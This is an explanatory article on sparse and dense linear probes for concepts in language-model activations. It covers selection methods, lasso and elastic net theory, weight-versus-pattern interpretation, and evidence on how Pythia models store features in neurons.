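# Sparse and dense concept probes in language models: faithfulness and legibility

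## What is a concept probe, and what makes one sparse?

A concept probe is a small classifier that predicts, from a language model's internal activations, whether a concept is present in the text the model is processing. The concept can be grammatical, such as the tense of a verb, or relevant to safety, such as whether a statement is false or a user intends harm. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network holds and at which layer. Probes can also serve as monitors, because a simple one adds almost no computation to running the model.

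Most probes use every activation at a layer. A sparse probe uses only a handful, few enough for a person to examine each one. This makes the probe easier to understand, but it doesn't show that the model represents the concept in those activations.

### From prompts to a classifier

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse and dense probes on the task of telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of requests for dangerous help, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. A prompt counted as harmful if the user asked for something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

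Smith and colleagues ran the prompts through the chat version of Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model with 9 billion parameters. Like nearly all current language models, it is a transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. The experimenter saves the activations at a chosen layer and token. Smith and colleagues got their most reliable results at layer 20. Reading the activations at the marker that closes the user's turn worked about as well as taking the highest value anywhere in the prompt, perhaps because the model gathers information about the whole request at that marker. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) instead read the last token of each prompt, which comes after all the relevant text.

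Each prompt is now a vector x with a label y, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Logistic regression, the usual choice of classifier, gives every number in x a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Training looks for the weights w and the offset b that minimise the log loss over the n training prompts:

L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

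The loss is large when the probe gives a confident wrong answer. Smith and colleagues had 4,046 training prompts. The language model itself does not change.

The weights w define a direction, and the probe measures how far an activation vector extends along it. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that this simple rule works despite the network's many nonlinear steps because the architecture requires it. Transformers pass information along through linear maps, so any feature that a later part of the model decodes through such a map must lie in a fixed linear subspace. To test this, they trained a small transformer on modular division and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. In some runs the network reached about 95% accuracy while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. A linear probe can therefore miss information that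 is present, although this is less likely in standard transformers, which have linear outputs.

What a probe learns also depends on the negative examples. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians. The probe cannot separate "politician" from "person" if the negative examples are random words, or from "anything political" if they are only the names of other people. Similarly, if none of the harmless examples in a set of prompts mentions a weapon, a probe that detects weapons will appear to detect harmful intent.

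### Neurons, the residual stream and SAE latents

A probe can read activations in several places. Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately, and the hidden units of that block are its neurons. Leaving out a normalising step, the block computes

a = σ(W h + c)

where h is the block's input, W and c are learned, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately. A neuron's activation is one entry of a. The largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, with 6.9 billion parameters, has about 524,000 neurons across its layers.

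The input h comes from the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as adding one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream.

For a sparse probe, the difference between the residual stream and neurons is important. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could scramble the coordinates of a word embedding with a linear map, undo the map in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically but has completely different individual coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues apply this to the residual stream. No single coordinate there has any particular reason to mean something, so a probe limited to ten coordinates reads ten more or less arbitrary numbers. Neurons are different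 because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, so they can't be freely scrambled without changing the model's behavior. Researchers call such coordinates a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes it possible for a single neuron to have its own meaning, but does not guarantee it.

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions but for many more that are almost perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it stored extra ones at overlapping angles. This overlap causes interference, where one active feature looks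 like faint activity in its neighbours. Researchers now dispute how far superposition describes the neurons of real language models. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression only in the residual stream, and Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes the best-known mixed neurons to ordinary and mostly fixable problems of network design.

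Superposition led many researchers to stop reading neurons and to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead, a history that Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, trace. An SAE is a second network. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of values z, and its decoder rebuilds the original as ĥ = b + Dz. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, write a common training objective as the average over many activations of

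‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Ω(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that pushes most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is an SAE latent, and the matching column of D is the direction it represents. Training uses no labels. Afterwards, a language model typically writes a short description of a latent based on the texts that activate it. One SAE used by Kantamneni and colleagues has about 131,000 latents, with around 114 active at a time. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that the objective rewards good reconstruction from few latents, and that we still have to test whether the latents match the model's own concepts.

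### Dense and sparse weights

The types of linear probe differ in what their training adds to the log loss L:

- A dense probe minimises L + λ Σⱼ wⱼ². This L2 penalty keeps the weights small but rarely makes any of them exactly zero, so the probe can draw on every dimension.
- An L1-regularised probe minimises L + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|. This penalty drives many weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ generally leaves fewer standing.
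- A k-sparse probe minimises L under the condition that at most k weights differ from zero. With k = 1 it is a single unit, a scale and an offset.

In practice the types overlap. Researchers often choose the k units by ranking them on how much their average activation differs between the two classes, though the choice is harder when several units carry the same signal. Kantamneni and colleagues ranked SAE latents this way, kept the top 16 for probes that are easy to interpret or the top 128 for better performance, and then fitted an L1-regularised probe to those. Smith and colleagues also tried the reverse, using an L1 penalty to pick the latents and then refitting the probe without it.

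The sparsity of a probe's weights is different from the sparsity of the activations it reads. SAE latents are sparse activations because nearly all of them are zero on any one prompt, but a probe on those latents can still be dense. Different prompts activate different latents, so a dense probe may depend on tens of thousands of them over a whole dataset even though only a hundred or so affect any single prediction. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports an intermediate case in its study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. A linear probe on SAE latents ended up with a few large weights and the rest near zero, while the weights of a residual-stream probe had no large outliers. The SAE probe was easier to interpret but less accurate.

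### Scoring a probe

A probe gives each prompt a score, and its users must choose a threshold above which a prompt counts as harmful. To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which some papers shorten to AUC), the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 1 means that every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor alarm when harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in ten thousand is harmful, even a 1% false alarm rate produces about a hundred false alarms for every harmful prompt.

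The score also depends on where the test prompts come from. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a probe was trained on and the data it is used on. Smith and colleagues created one by training with some jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals) and testing with others. They also tested on harmless requests that look harmful, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming text in capital letters. Kantamneni and colleagues translated prompts into another language, or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

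Distribution shift matters because a probe can learn patterns that aren't part of the concept. Smith and colleagues distinguish noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is a pattern peculiar to the training examples, and enough data removes its effect. A spurious correlation holds throughout the original dataset but isn't part of the concept, so new test examples from the same source won't expose it. In their data, the harmful and harmless prompts differed in small formatting details, such as ending in a bracket. A probe could detect these differences, and the team removed them before running the comparison. True signal still predicts the concept after the shift.

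### Legible and faithful

A probe is legible when a person can inspect its inputs and weights and describe what it relies on. This is possible for a probe on eight SAE latents with accurate descriptions, but not for a probe on every coordinate of the residual stream. One can still look at which texts the residual-stream probe scores highest. A probe is faithful when it measures the concept as the model represents and uses it.

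A legible probe can mislead readers about what it detects. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a latent described as "mentions of living rooms", which picked out English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the latent was not active on the French for "living room". The latent therefore tracked something much closer to an English phrase than to the concept of a kind of room, which its description suggests. The test does not show whether the model has a more general concept elsewhere.

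Faithfulness covers several claims that need different evidence. In their survey of 138 SAE studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues set separate standards for claims about a feature's description, its predictive value and its role in the model's computation. For probes, it helps to separate claims about detection, localisation and use.

Detection means that the probe predicts the concept. The evidence for this is the probe's performance on unseen prompts, ideally under distribution shift and compared with a sensible baseline. These checks matter because probes can reach high accuracy even on random control tasks, as *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes from earlier work.

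A probe localises a concept if its units are where the model stores that concept. To support this claim, a researcher has to show that the same units are selected when the training sample changes and that units outside the set do not carry the concept equally well. Either condition can fail because an L1 penalty chooses somewhat arbitrarily among correlated units, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a search for the sparsest probe can miss important neurons that duplicate one another.

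A model uses a probe's units if the model's behaviour depends on them. Testing this requires an intervention, in which researchers change the units and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted, while controlling for general damage to the model. A probe could identify harmful prompts perfectly using a unit for violent vocabulary, even if the model's refusals depended on something else.

### Opposed expectations about sparsity

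Smith and colleagues initially expected sparse probes to handle distribution shift better. They assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of basic concepts such as danger, violence and profanity, each with its own latent or small cluster of latents. A probe with few weights would then rely on those latents and have little capacity to fit spurious patterns, whereas a dense probe could fit many weak ones at once. Gurnee and colleagues similarly argue that a very small probe on neurons cannot memorise everything that happens to accompany a concept, so its success is more reliable evidence that the model represents the concept explicitly.

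A sparse probe discards real signal when a concept is spread across many units. Suppose that a hundred units each shift by 0.3 standard deviations when a prompt is harmful, with independent, normally distributed noise. A probe on one unit has an AUROC of about 0.58, a probe on ten reaches 0.75, and a probe on all hundred reaches 0.98. A probe on SAE latents also loses information because the SAE's reconstruction is never exact, and the probe has no access to what the SAE left out.

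In hindsight, Smith and colleagues were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should give sparse probes an advantage. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few basic concepts, and the SAE's dictionary may lack some of the directions that matter. They also note that spurious patterns may have latents just as good as those for the true signal, which seems the most damaging point against sparsity. For example, if a single latent detects whether a text ends in a bracket, while harmful intent is spread over fifty latents, the one-latent probe that does best on the training data may well detect brackets instead of harmful intent.

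## Which units does a sparse probe choose when several carry the same signal?

Building a k-sparse probe means choosing which k units it may use, and there are too many possible sets to try them all. One layer of the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has 16,384 neurons, which gives about 10²⁹ sets of eight. Practical methods therefore use shortcuts, and when many neurons carry similar information, different shortcuts can select different neurons with nearly the same accuracy.

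### Why exact selection is hard

Finding the best set of k units is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the number of units.

Sparse regression is hard in general because it can be used to solve a known hard puzzle. The puzzle is to pick 100 teams from a long list of three-person teams, drawn from 300 people, so that everyone is included exactly once. Each team becomes a column of 300 numbers, with a 1 for each member and a 0 for everyone else. A regression with at most 100 non-zero weights can reproduce a column of 300 ones if and only if such a choice of teams exists. A fast general method for sparse regression would therefore also be a fast way to solve this puzzle, which is NP-complete.

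This is the worst case, and exact search is often feasible when k is small and there are few candidates. In practice, the problem is that a unit's value depends on which other units are in the set. A neuron can be useful only in combination with another, or work very well alone but be redundant in a set that already carries the same signal.

### Five selection methods

The simplest method is the ranking by class-mean difference, which gives neuron j the score

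sⱼ = (1/|P|) Σ_{i∈P} xᵢⱼ − (1/|N|) Σ_{i∈N} xᵢⱼ

Here P is the set of positive examples, N is the set of negative ones, and xᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron j on example i. The probe uses the k neurons with the largest absolute scores.

Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. With balanced classes, a neuron that fully determines the label scores one bit and an irrelevant neuron scores zero. Mutual information can detect relationships that a difference in means misses, such as a neuron whose activation is either very high or very low on harmful prompts and in between on harmless ones. But a linear probe can't exploit that pattern using the neuron alone, so the neuron may be useless to the probe despite its high score.

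Both of these methods score one neuron at a time. To rank by L1 coefficients, the researcher instead trains one logistic regression with an L1 penalty on all the candidates together and sorts them by absolute weight. A neuron whose information is already available from the others tends to get little or no weight.

Adaptive thresholding first trains a probe jointly on many neurons, with a mixture of L1 and L2 penalties. It keeps the k neurons with the largest weights, trains a new probe on those, and repeats this with smaller and smaller k, for example 1,024, then 256, 64, 16 and 8. Retraining at each step helps because a neuron's weight can grow once a correlated neuron has dropped out.

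Optimal sparse probing looks for the set with the lowest possible training loss, and can prove that it has found it. Let c(S) be the lowest loss that a probe on the set S can reach. Gurnee and colleagues use the hinge loss of a support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, together with an L2 penalty. The cutting-plane algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute c for one set of k neurons.
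2. Use the slope of c at that set to draw a linear lower bound on the loss of every other set.
3. Move to the set with the smallest lower bound, compute its actual loss, and add the new bound to the old ones.
4. Stop when no set has a lower bound below the best loss found so far.

Each bound can rule out a huge number of sets without anyone training a probe on them. However, the solution is guaranteed to be optimal only for the loss that includes the L2 penalty, and Gurnee and colleagues often had to set that penalty fairly high to make the search converge quickly.

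After selecting k neurons, Gurnee and colleagues always train a new logistic regression on them. Methods that rank neurons by mean difference or mutual information need this step to produce a probe, because their scores aren't weights. L1 regression does produce weights, but the penalty shrinks them towards zero, and they come from a fit that included neurons outside the final k. Refitting also ensures that every method's probe is trained the same way, so differences in accuracy reflect the choice of neurons.

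The comparison by Gurnee and colleagues covers over 100 features in seven models. The table shows the average F1 score on unseen text at each feature's best layer. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positive examples the probe flags).

| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
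| Class-mean difference | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 coefficients | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The differences between the methods are small, and optimal sparse probing, the method with a formal guarantee, doesn't come first at k = 8. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues let it search only the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference, and it often hit a 60-second limit. The other methods started from the top 1,024 neurons by the same measure. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the mean difference for speed, adaptive thresholding for trying many values of k, and optimal sparse probing for anyone who needs the guarantee.

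L1 coefficients do worst of the real methods at k = 1 and best at k = 8. They probably do better at k = 8 because ranking neurons one at a time fills the list with near-copies. If the eight highest-scoring neurons all respond to the same thing, the last seven add little, and a weaker neuron with different information is left out. L1 avoids this by fitting all the neurons jointly, but the way it handles near-copies causes a different problem.

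### Two neurons with the same signal

Suppose that neurons A and B have identical activations on every prompt, and that the best probe needs a total weight of 2 on their shared signal. All three of these probes make the same predictions:

| Weights on A and B | L1 cost | Squared L2 cost |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 4 |

When neurons carry the same signal, the L2 penalty favours splitting the weight equally between them. The L1 penalty is the same however the weight is split, so neither the data nor the penalty determines which neuron appears in the probe, and the result depends on the software. A solver that starts from zero and fully optimises one weight at a time will put all the weight on whichever neuron it visits first.

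Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove more generally that a strictly convex penalty, such as the squared L2 penalty, gives identical variables identical weights. If the weights differed, replacing both with their average would leave every prediction unchanged and reduce the penalty. The L1 penalty is convex but not strictly convex, and with identical variables the L1-penalized problem doesn't have a unique solution.

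Real neurons are rarely identical, and small differences between them then determine which one a sparse probe chooses. Suppose B's activations are exactly 1.1 times A's, so both carry the same information. A probe that uses only A still needs a weight of 2, but one that uses only B needs 2/1.1, or about 1.82. The L1 penalty therefore puts all the weight on B, while the L2 penalty still splits it almost evenly, with about 0.90 on A and 1.00 on B.

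Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation removes this effect of scale but brings back the exact tie. The choice between similarly predictive neurons then depends on chance in the training sample. Suppose two neurons separate the classes by 1.00 and 0.98 standard deviations and have a correlation of 0.9 within each class. With 500 training prompts per class, ranking by mean difference puts the weaker neuron first in about one in four samples. Probes using either neuron would perform almost equally well, but a reader would see a different neuron in each. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* found conditions that favor such swaps in a real model, where 19 of 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with some other feature.

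### The elastic net

The standard remedy is the elastic net, which Zou and Hastie introduced. It combines the two penalties and minimises

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ₂ Σⱼ βⱼ² + λ₁ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where X holds the activations, y the labels and β the weights. For the identical neurons A and B, using only one of them costs 2λ₁ + 4λ₂, while the equal split costs 2λ₁ + 2λ₂. The L2 part therefore breaks the tie in favour of keeping both, and the L1 part still removes units that contribute too little.

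Near-copies also get similar weights. For two standardised variables with correlation ρ and weights of the same sign, Zou and Hastie show that the difference between the weights, relative to the size of the labels, is at most

(1/λ₂) √(2(1 − ρ))

At a correlation of 0.98 this limit is a fifth of its value at a correlation of 0.5.

Zou and Hastie compared the elastic net with the lasso, which is L1-regularised regression with a squared-error loss. One of their simulations had 15 relevant variables, in three groups of five near-copies, and 25 irrelevant ones. With 50 training observations, the lasso kept a median of 11 variables and the elastic net kept 16. The elastic net's median prediction error was lower, at 34.5 against 46.6. The lasso also can't select more variables than there are observations, which could matter for a probe on 100,000 SAE latents with a few hundred labelled prompts.

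As λ₂ grows very large, the elastic net comes to score each unit separately and drop those below a threshold. With two classes and standardised activations, this is the same as ranking units by the difference between their class means. The elastic net can therefore range from selecting one representative of each group of units that carry the same signal to selecting every member.

Keeping the whole group shows the alternatives more fully, but a list of 40 neurons is harder to inspect than a list of eight. A strict limit on k also means the probe must again choose between units that carry the same signal. With k = 1, an elastic net can give A and B equal weight, but the final cut still has to drop one of them. I expect adaptive thresholding to have the same weakness, because it also ends with a cut.

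### When the lasso finds the right variables

Statisticians have worked out when the lasso recovers the true variables, meaning the ones with non-zero weights in the equation that generated the labels. Genovese, Jin and Wasserman (2009), in *Revisiting Marginal Regression*, set out the conditions for data without noise. No relevant variable may be an exact combination of the other relevant ones, which already rules out identical twins such as A and B. The true weights must be large enough to survive the penalty. The remaining requirement, the irrepresentable condition, is the demanding one:

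max |C_NS C_SS⁻¹ sgn(β_S)| ≤ 1

C_SS contains the correlations among the relevant variables, C_NS those between irrelevant and relevant variables, and sgn(β_S) the signs of the true weights. Roughly, the relevant variables must not reproduce any irrelevant one too well.

For example, suppose the label is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent, and an irrelevant unit x₃ has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. The left side of the condition is then 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the lasso fails. Giving x₃ a small weight t adds t to the penalty, but it lets the weights on x₁ and x₂ each shrink by 0.6t, which removes 1.2t. The extra prediction error grows only with t², so a small enough t always lowers the total loss, however much data there is.

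The condition gets harder to meet as a concept spreads across more units. With s independent relevant units whose weights share a sign, an irrelevant unit violates the condition if its correlation with each of them exceeds 1/s, which is 0.02 for 50 relevant units. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) notes that the condition can become restrictive in high dimensions. Probes normally use logistic rather than squared-error loss, but *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* (2016) describes a generalised version for other losses and finds that it is also easy to violate.

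A lasso that selects the wrong units can still predict well. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) shows that the estimated weights can approach the true ones in overall distance even when the condition fails and the lasso gives non-zero weights to the wrong set of units. Good accuracy on new prompts is therefore weak evidence that an L1-regularised probe has found the right units.

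Ranking variables one at a time works only if every relevant variable correlates more strongly with the label than every irrelevant one. This condition also fails in the example above, where x₃ correlates with the label more strongly than x₁ or x₂ does. Genovese and colleagues find that neither method is always better. The lasso works for a wider range of true weights, while ranking works better when relevant variables nearly duplicate one another. They also prove that whenever the relevant variables are correlated, some choice of true weights leaves one of them uncorrelated with the label, so ranking can't find it however much data there is.

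### Weights and patterns

All of this theory assumes that a weighted sum of certain variables produces the label. For a concept probe, the dependence usually runs the other way, because the prompt's content affects the activations. A unit can then help predict a concept without carrying any information about it.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this problem for brain recordings, where measurement channels take the place of neurons. In their simplest example, one channel contains a signal plus a disturbance such as a heartbeat, and another contains only the disturbance. Translated to two neurons, this gives

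x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Let s be +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and let d be standard normal noise independent of s. Suppose two neurons have activations x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. The dense probe x₁ − x₂ equals s, so it classifies every prompt correctly. x₂ has the same distribution in both classes, so by itself it carries no information about harm. The probe still gives both neurons weights of equal size, because subtracting x₂ cancels the noise in x₁.

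The best 1-sparse probe uses x₁, the right neuron. It classifies about 84% of prompts correctly, with an AUROC of 0.92. In this example, sparsity improves localisation but worsens detection.

An L1 penalty can select x₁ alone or both x₁ and x₂, depending on its strength. With a squared-error loss, lowering the penalty from a high value first adds x₁ to the probe, then adds x₂ once the penalty is below a third of the level at which x₁ entered. A researcher who tunes the penalty for accuracy will probably get both neurons and may describe x₂ as a detector of harmful intent.

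Gurnee and colleagues' filtering step would have removed x₂ from the start, because its class-mean difference is zero. Their optimal sparse probes are optimal only among the neurons that pass this filter. The filter makes the chosen neurons easier to interpret, but it can hide how much accuracy a noise-cancelling neuron would have added.

Haufe and colleagues separate a probe's weights from its pattern. The weights w tell us how to combine the channels to estimate the signal. The pattern a tells us how strongly the estimated signal appears in each channel. For a probe with one output ŝ = w·x, the pattern is

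a = Σₓ w / Var(ŝ)

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, the variances of x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 1, and their covariance is 1. The weights (1, −1) then give the pattern (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in x₁ alone.

Applying the formula to the 1-sparse probe gives a worse result. Its weights are (1, 0), but its pattern is (1, 0.5), because its output still contains d and so does x₂. Haufe and colleagues warn that a pattern is only as good as the estimate of the signal behind it. Computing each neuron's covariance with the label instead avoids the problem and gives (1, 0) here. Haufe and colleagues show that the two calculations agree up to scale for a least-squares probe. With two classes, that covariance is also proportional to the class-mean difference, so selecting neurons by that difference, the crudest method, is a reasonable way to find which ones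 carry a signal.

The test of these ideas used simulated recordings from 64 channels, where a strong distractor partly overlapped a weak signal. The table shows the correlation between each method's values and the true pattern.

| Method | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Unregularised weights | 0.44 |
| L1-regularised weights | 0.65 |
| L2-regularised weights | 0.76 |
| Covariance of each channel with the label, and transformed weights | 0.96–0.99 |

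The L1 weights were sparse but matched the true pattern less well than the L2 weights did. Across repetitions, all the classifiers consistently put large weights on an area with no signal. A unit that a probe selects in every sample may therefore be cancelling noise rather than carrying the concept.

Haufe and colleagues conclude that making the weights sparse does not make them interpretable. Sparse weights can extract a signal present in many channels, and dense weights can extract one present in a single channel. A pattern instead describes how each channel varies with the extracted signal. The paper suggests putting the L1 penalty on the pattern when there is good reason to expect the signal in only a few places. For language models, this would mean keeping a dense probe for detection and publishing a short list of the units that vary most with its output. Some neuroscientists already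 report patterns in place of weights. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* converts weights to patterns before comparing brain regions.

A weakness of patterns is that they include every unit that varies with the label, even a neuron that tracks a spurious correlation.

Noise cancellation can also fail when the data change. Suppose that on new prompts the noise in x₂ is independent of the noise in x₁ but the same size. The dense probe's accuracy then falls from 100% to about 76%, while the 1-sparse probe stays at 84%. This is an argument for sparsity under distribution shift, but it depends on the relationship between the neurons changing while the signal in x₁ stays the same.

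### Sparsity depends on the basis

The number of units that a probe needs also depends on the coordinates in which we write the activations. For example, a probe with the direction (1, 1)/√2 has two non-zero coordinates. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees so that one of them points along this direction, the same direction becomes (1, 0). The probe goes from 2-sparse to 1-sparse and its L1 norm falls from 1.41 to 1, but its L2 norm stays at 1 and its predictions don't change.

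In any number of dimensions, some rotation makes any given dense probe 1-sparse without changing its predictions. A probe's sparsity is therefore informative about the representation only if there is a reason to prefer the coordinates. An L2-regularised probe doesn't depend on the choice of rotation, because rotating the coordinates changes neither its predictions nor its penalty, though stretching the axes does change the penalty.

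In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that, under some technical assumptions, if two language models always produce the same outputs, an invertible linear map plus a shift connects their final hidden representations. Every linear probe on one model therefore has an equivalent on the other, but the equivalent of a sparse probe is generally not sparse. A concept could appear to need one coordinate in one model and thousands in the other, even though the models behave identically.

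A sparse probe is hard to interpret in the residual stream because a concept's direction may not align with individual coordinates. If the direction is random relative to the axes of a 4,096-dimensional stream, its ten largest coordinates contain only about 3% of its squared length. A 10-sparse probe would then miss nearly all of the direction, even if the model represented the concept perfectly along it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, however, that quirks of the optimiser may give some residual coordinates a special role.

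Rotating the axes of a layer of neurons changes its computation because neurons apply a nonlinear function. The ReLU function, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees as above, (1, −1) becomes (0, −√2), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). Rotating back then gives (0, 0) instead of (1, 0).

To test whether this difference shows up in practice, Gurnee and colleagues trained 1-sparse probes to recognise compound words such as "social security" in the early layers of a one-billion-parameter model, first on individual neurons and then on random linear combinations of them. The best 50 neurons predicted the compound words better than the best 50 random combinations. This supports using neurons as the units for sparse probes, although random combinations are a weak baseline.

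SAE latents are an intermediate case. They have their own nonlinearity, so one can't rotate them freely either, but their axes come from the SAE's training, not from the model. A concept that takes one latent in one dictionary may take twenty in another, so a short list of latents partly reflects how the SAE divided the activations.

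## Are concepts stored in a few neurons to begin with?

A sparse probe can be faithful only if the model stores the concept in a few of the units that the probe reads. If the model spreads the concept over a thousand neurons, a probe on eight of them may still predict the label, but it can't capture how the model represents the concept.

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether language models store features in a few neurons. They used seven models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features ranged from a word's capitalisation and part of speech to a file's programming language and a person's occupation. For each feature, they trained probes on k neurons, with k falling from 256 to 1, and recorded the F1 score at the best layer. If the score barely drops as k falls, a few neurons are enough to detect the feature.

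Whether larger models needed fewer neurons depended on the feature. They needed fewer for programming languages and facts about people, but about the same number for parts of speech and compound words. For some of the simplest features of the text, the smallest models needed the fewest. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that two tendencies work against each other. A larger model learns rarer features and has neurons to spare for them, but it can also split a feature that has one neuron in a smaller model into several more specific features. A small model might have a single neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and capitals used for shouting online, so a probe for capitals needs more neurons in the larger model.

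### Three neurons for "social security"

A language model receives "social security" as two tokens, which it must combine into a new meaning. Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 such compound words. Their negative examples were pairs that share only one of the two words, so a neuron for just "social" or just "security" could not distinguish the compound from all of them.

Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a much wider range of text they responded to many different, unrelated phrases. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Looking only at its strongest activations would hide this, because 16 of the top 20 in a sample of 10 billion tokens fell on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

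The team found three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security". Each also responds to other things, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination in the data. To see why, suppose each neuron responds strongly to 1% of all word pairs and the three sets are unrelated. Then only one pair in a million activates all three. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, so about 2,500 would still activate all three, but most of those never occur in real text. Also, only one pair can end at any given token, so other phrases can't add to the neurons' activity there.

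A 3-sparse probe for "social security" is therefore accurate, and it reads the phrase roughly as the model stores it. But it isn't very legible, because none of its three neurons represents "social security" on its own. Gurnee and colleagues believe that early layers routinely store phrases this way, and they found indirect support in the weights. Toy models of superposition combine large input weights with negative biases, and in Pythia this pattern is much stronger in roughly the first quarter of the layers than in the rest.

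### One neuron for French

Some features often occur together, so they would often interfere if they shared neurons. A passage can be in French, about chemistry and in the form of a question all at once. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expected features that describe a whole passage to have dedicated neurons, and they found such neurons, mostly in the middle layers. One is active on French text, another on code in the language Go, and another on patent documents. The neurons seem to help the model interpret ambiguous tokens. Many programming languages have a "return" keyword, for example, but the Go neuron is active on it only in Go code.

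To check that the model uses these neurons, the team set one to zero and measured the rise in the model's loss, the error in its predictions of the next token. In the smallest model, removing a single neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

The largest model has about 43 times as many neurons as the smallest, and the effect is 40 times smaller. The match may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with the larger model spreading the same work over more neurons. Other neurons may duplicate the French neuron or handle narrower parts of French, such as verbs. Either way, a 1-sparse probe could detect French very well in the largest model while reading only a small part of what the model uses to process it.

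Even the French neuron may not represent only French, since it also responds to French names in English text. Many of the code neurons switch off inside comments. Gurnee and colleagues call these neurons apparently monosemantic, meaning that they seem to respond to only one feature, but stress that this is hard to prove. For the French neuron, a proof would require defining exactly what counts as French and then checking billions of tokens for exceptions.

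### Different storage, similar scores

If one neuron detects a feature badly and several detect it well, the cause may be superposition, but the feature may also be a union of finer features or a combination of broader ones. In examples from Gurnee and colleagues, a model could represent athletes (a union) through separate neurons for each sport, and living female soccer players (a combination) through neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer".

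| How the layer stores the feature | Typical result with one neuron | Neurons active on a positive example |
|---|---|---|
| One dedicated neuron | Accurate | That neuron |
| Union of finer features | Misses many positives | Different ones for different examples |
| Combination of broader features | Many false alarms | All of them |
| Superposition | Many false alarms | All of them |

Checking which neurons are active together can identify a union, but it can't distinguish a combination from superposition. That requires looking at what else each neuron responds to. When the team did this for their athlete neurons, most responded to anything about a particular sport, though the hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada.

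Test sets can also miss rare triggers. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of the times it activated. The rest were section headings. The test set missed this because its negative examples were random tokens, very few of which are in headings.

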